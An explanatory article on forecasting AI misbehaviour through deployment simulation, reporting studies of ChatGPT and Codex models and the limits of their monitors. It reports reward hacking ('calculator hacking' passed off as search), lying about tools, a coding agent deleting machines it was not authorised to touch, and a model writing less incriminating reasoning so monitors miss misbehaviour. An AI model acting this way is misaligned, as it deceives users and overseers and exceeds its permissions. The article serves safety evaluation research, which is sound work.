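The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that every rate would stay where it was. They registered a scoring rule for this test. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, a forecast *p* receives the penalty

*−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N*

which is smallest when *p* equals the observed rate *K/N*. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.6567, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. So the test gave no support to the hypothesis.

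The rule gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. The penalty for being wrong by a factor of two is 100 times as large at 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000. Fabricated facts were the most common failure, and the forecast for them was too low by a factor of 2.5. Without that category, the simulation's average penalty is lower than that of the old rates. The result still counts against the simulation, because the researchers chose the rule themselves and fabricating facts is not a minor failure for a chatbot.

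An error in the same category also changed the result. In the registered forecasts, the researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the average favoured the simulation, though not significantly (p = 0.199). They found and corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and published both results, although the correction counted against their method.

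Their second hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than estimates based on the difficult prompts. It was more accurate for 6 of the 9 failures that both methods covered (p = 0.0469, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because it depends on another correction made after the outcomes were known. The forecasts they registered before the release supported neither hypothesis (p = 0.642 and 0.135).

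They point out that the simulation did better when rates changed more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is partly a result of how they divided the failures, since assuming no change is bound to do badly where there was a change. A developer also can't know beforehand which group a failure will fall into. Even so, a developer might reasonably accept small errors about stable failures in return for a warning about one whose rate is going to triple. The simulation gave that warning for lying about tools, but for calculator hacking it predicted a change in the wrong direction.

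### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of doing sums in its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something, a form of reward hacking that the researchers called calculator hacking. The sum may well be right, but the user may believe that the answer came from a source.

GPT-5.1 introduced the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the four releases. The audit that would have caught it before release examined GPT-5.1's continuations of conversations that people had held with GPT-5. Those earlier conversations can't have contained the new behaviour. The openings of conversations with an old model can therefore expose a failure that only the new model has, provided that ordinary requests are enough to trigger it.

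For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur above their detection limit, and they found none when they audited real conversations. This was fairly easy to predict, because nothing new had appeared with GPT-5.2 either.

Williams and colleagues already knew about calculator hacking but still underestimated its rate. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but a forecast for a dangerous behaviour could be just as wrong, so a low forecast alone doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

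### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product properly. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had actually begun with GPT-5.4. This third rate splits the error into two parts:

*forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ actual rate)*

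The first ratio on the right compares old openings with new ones, both in the simulation. The second compares the simulation with real use on the same kind of openings. Errors from the two sources can offset each other. If using old openings doubles the forecast and using the simulation halves it, the forecast will match real use exactly.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since corrected. Calculator hacking seems especially likely to change with the software around the model, because it depends on the browsing tool.

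In this study, users' new requests mattered less than engineering faults. People who think that only release reveals failures would expect the opposite, because they believe a laboratory can't foresee those requests. But only a few months separated GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.4, and people used both for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

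The actual rate can change while a model is in use. The researchers measured it for GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after release. For earlier models, rates often changed more from week to week under the same model than when a new model arrived, although OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during those weeks. The researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error from old openings, but an accurate forecast may still be out of date three months later.

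### Forecasting what coding agents will do

The ChatGPT study left out Codex, where a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. For this kind of work, OpenAI used the tool simulator described earlier, which was most realistic when it had access to the original session and other records.

The record of the original session turned out to be useful partly because it includes tool failures. Real tools fail when a service is down or a connection drops, and models often misbehave when a failure is unexpected. A simulator in which every tool worked would therefore make a model look better behaved than it is. The record helps less when the new model takes very different steps from the old one, which is likely to happen more often as models improve.

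A realistic session is useful for forecasting only if models misbehave in it as often as they do in real work. OpenAI checked this by having GPT-5.4 repeat its own sessions, and it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.5 in the same sessions and found more misbehaviour in most categories. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly all of the increase was in minor misbehaviour, and serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of sessions for both models.

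The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides the better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted serious misbehaviour would be more common than with GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of employees' real work then showed increases of similar size. Misbehaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three remote machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be lost. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* drew many of its observations about the model from this kind of simulation.

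For this forecast OpenAI took some of the openings from employees' work with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had done with GPT-5.5. These forecasts therefore drew on limited use of the new model as well as use of the previous one, which makes them evidence for the view that limited use is enough, as well as for simulation.

The monitor that reads these sessions can underrate new kinds of failure. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then showing it examples of that kind. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least the second-highest severity rating it uses in practice, but it rated fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's staff mostly read sessions rated serious, so at the time more than half of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind might never have reached a person. OpenAI said it was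 building further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

By September the forecast was more favourable. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which the monitors read. Some of the drop may therefore be because the monitors missed more misbehaviour. Running the same monitors on Astra's real sessions would not settle this, because they would miss the same things.

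### Comparing two simulations

OpenAI has also changed how it forecasts ChatGPT's behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared one simulation with another:

*predicted change = rate for GPT-5.6 on GPT-5.5's openings ÷ rate for GPT-5.5 on the same openings*

If the simulation misses half the instances of a failure in both models, the ratio of their failure rates is still correct. Using the ratio is a sensible response to the errors in the GPT-5.4 study, but it works only when the simulation distorts both models' behaviour to the same degree.

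The comparison predicted little overall change in unsafe content, but OpenAI judged the changes in two categories unlikely to be noise. Forbidden sexual content was expected to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unsafe answers about mental health were expected to fall by about the same proportion. OpenAI used a lenient test, under which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed, and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so one of the two results could easily be due to chance.

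OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6's simulated replies. On its own, that is only mildly reassuring, because the simulation of GPT-5.4 had missed nearly all of that model's calculator hacking. But the simulator seems to have improved. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own users' conversations, the median error was 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misalignment, although some of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

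After the GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI's improvements changed the procedure so much that the company could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with what happened. It promised to make such checks a priority for later models. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which OpenAI had published a check of forecasts frozen before anyone saw the outcomes. A developer needs to keep improving its procedure, but it also needs to hold the procedure fixed long enough to check a forecast. It could do both by keeping a copy of the old procedure and running it alongside the new one.

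### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers without access to a company's private records can use WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The users got free access between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. These conversations represent modern use poorly. In OpenAI's sample of them, about two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

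Forecasts made from public WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each continue 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is useful for rough comparisons but much too unreliable for telling apart models that behave similarly.

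Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors in a companion article, because they included two more models, o3 and GPT-5. Their predictions for misalignment were off by an average factor of 3.6 across all five models and 2.5 across the paper's three. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, so they also tested hiding it from the grader. The average error rose to a factor of 4.0 for the five models and 3.1 for the three. Judgments about whether a model had concealed its uncertainty became less accurate than any others, as might be expected, since a model is likely to express doubts in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer. Of all their predictions, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

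GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on requests from WildChat at about the rate seen in real use, although people had written those requests two years before the model existed. This is probably the strongest evidence that old conversations can reveal new failures.

The six failures most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, were much harder to predict. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these about 37 times as large as for the rest, but they don't explain how they calculated that figure. It can't be on the same scale as their average of 3.6, because an error factor is never below 1 and the six make up most of the misalignment categories, so errors 37 times as large would push the average above 25. Predictions for these six were also significantly worse on their likelihood-based measure, so the conclusion that WildChat is a poor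 guide to agents is better supported than the figure of 37.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different companies. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 conversation openings, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models, which is surprisingly close given that WildChat contains everyday chat and Petri uses scenarios invented to provoke deception or sabotage.

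One explanation for the agreement is that a model's everyday conduct may help predict how it behaves when the stakes are high. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll also take seriously, is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as excessive compliance and invented facts. If so, the score would be less useful as a measure of rare and serious failures. Newer models also tend to do better on both tests, which would produce some agreement even if the tests measured different things.

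The comparison has some weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have rated other OpenAI models more favorably. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

### What the method needs from earlier releases

Deployment simulation exposes nobody to the new model, but it depends on people having used an earlier one, which in most cases was already public. The evidence therefore best fits the middle position in the dispute over release, that laboratory results forecast real rates only after correction with data from limited use or an earlier model. The researchers predicted the rise in lying about tools before release, which counts against the view that wide release is always necessary. But their method needs openings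 from real conversations, and it is unclear how the laboratory alone would supply them.

The dependence on past conversations matters little when a company replaces a chatbot with a slightly better one, because people will go on asking about their homework and their health. It matters much more when a model can do something new. If a company lets its model make payments for the first time, earlier conversations won't show how people phrase such requests or which shops they use, so simulating millions of those conversations would teach the developer almost nothing about payments.

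A small trial can supply the missing data. Suppose 1,000 volunteers use the payment feature for a month and produce 20,000 conversations. The developer can replay the openings of those conversations with every later version of the model, testing each repair without exposing volunteers to the fault again. OpenAI did something similar when it included employees' work with nearly finished models. The trial would still have to include the kinds of people who will use the feature later. OpenAI also doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

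Nobody can check a forecast against real use if the company shelves the model, so the published checks cover only models that looked safe enough to release. Exaggerated warnings are therefore harder to discover than failures the simulation missed.

All of these results come from researchers at OpenAI, who used the company's own graders and, for the comparison with real use, data from its own customers. Outsiders can use WildChat to repeat the first four steps on any model they can access, but not the fifth, because only the developer knows how often its model misbehaved in use. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. WildChat contains only conversations with ChatGPT's early models, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models.
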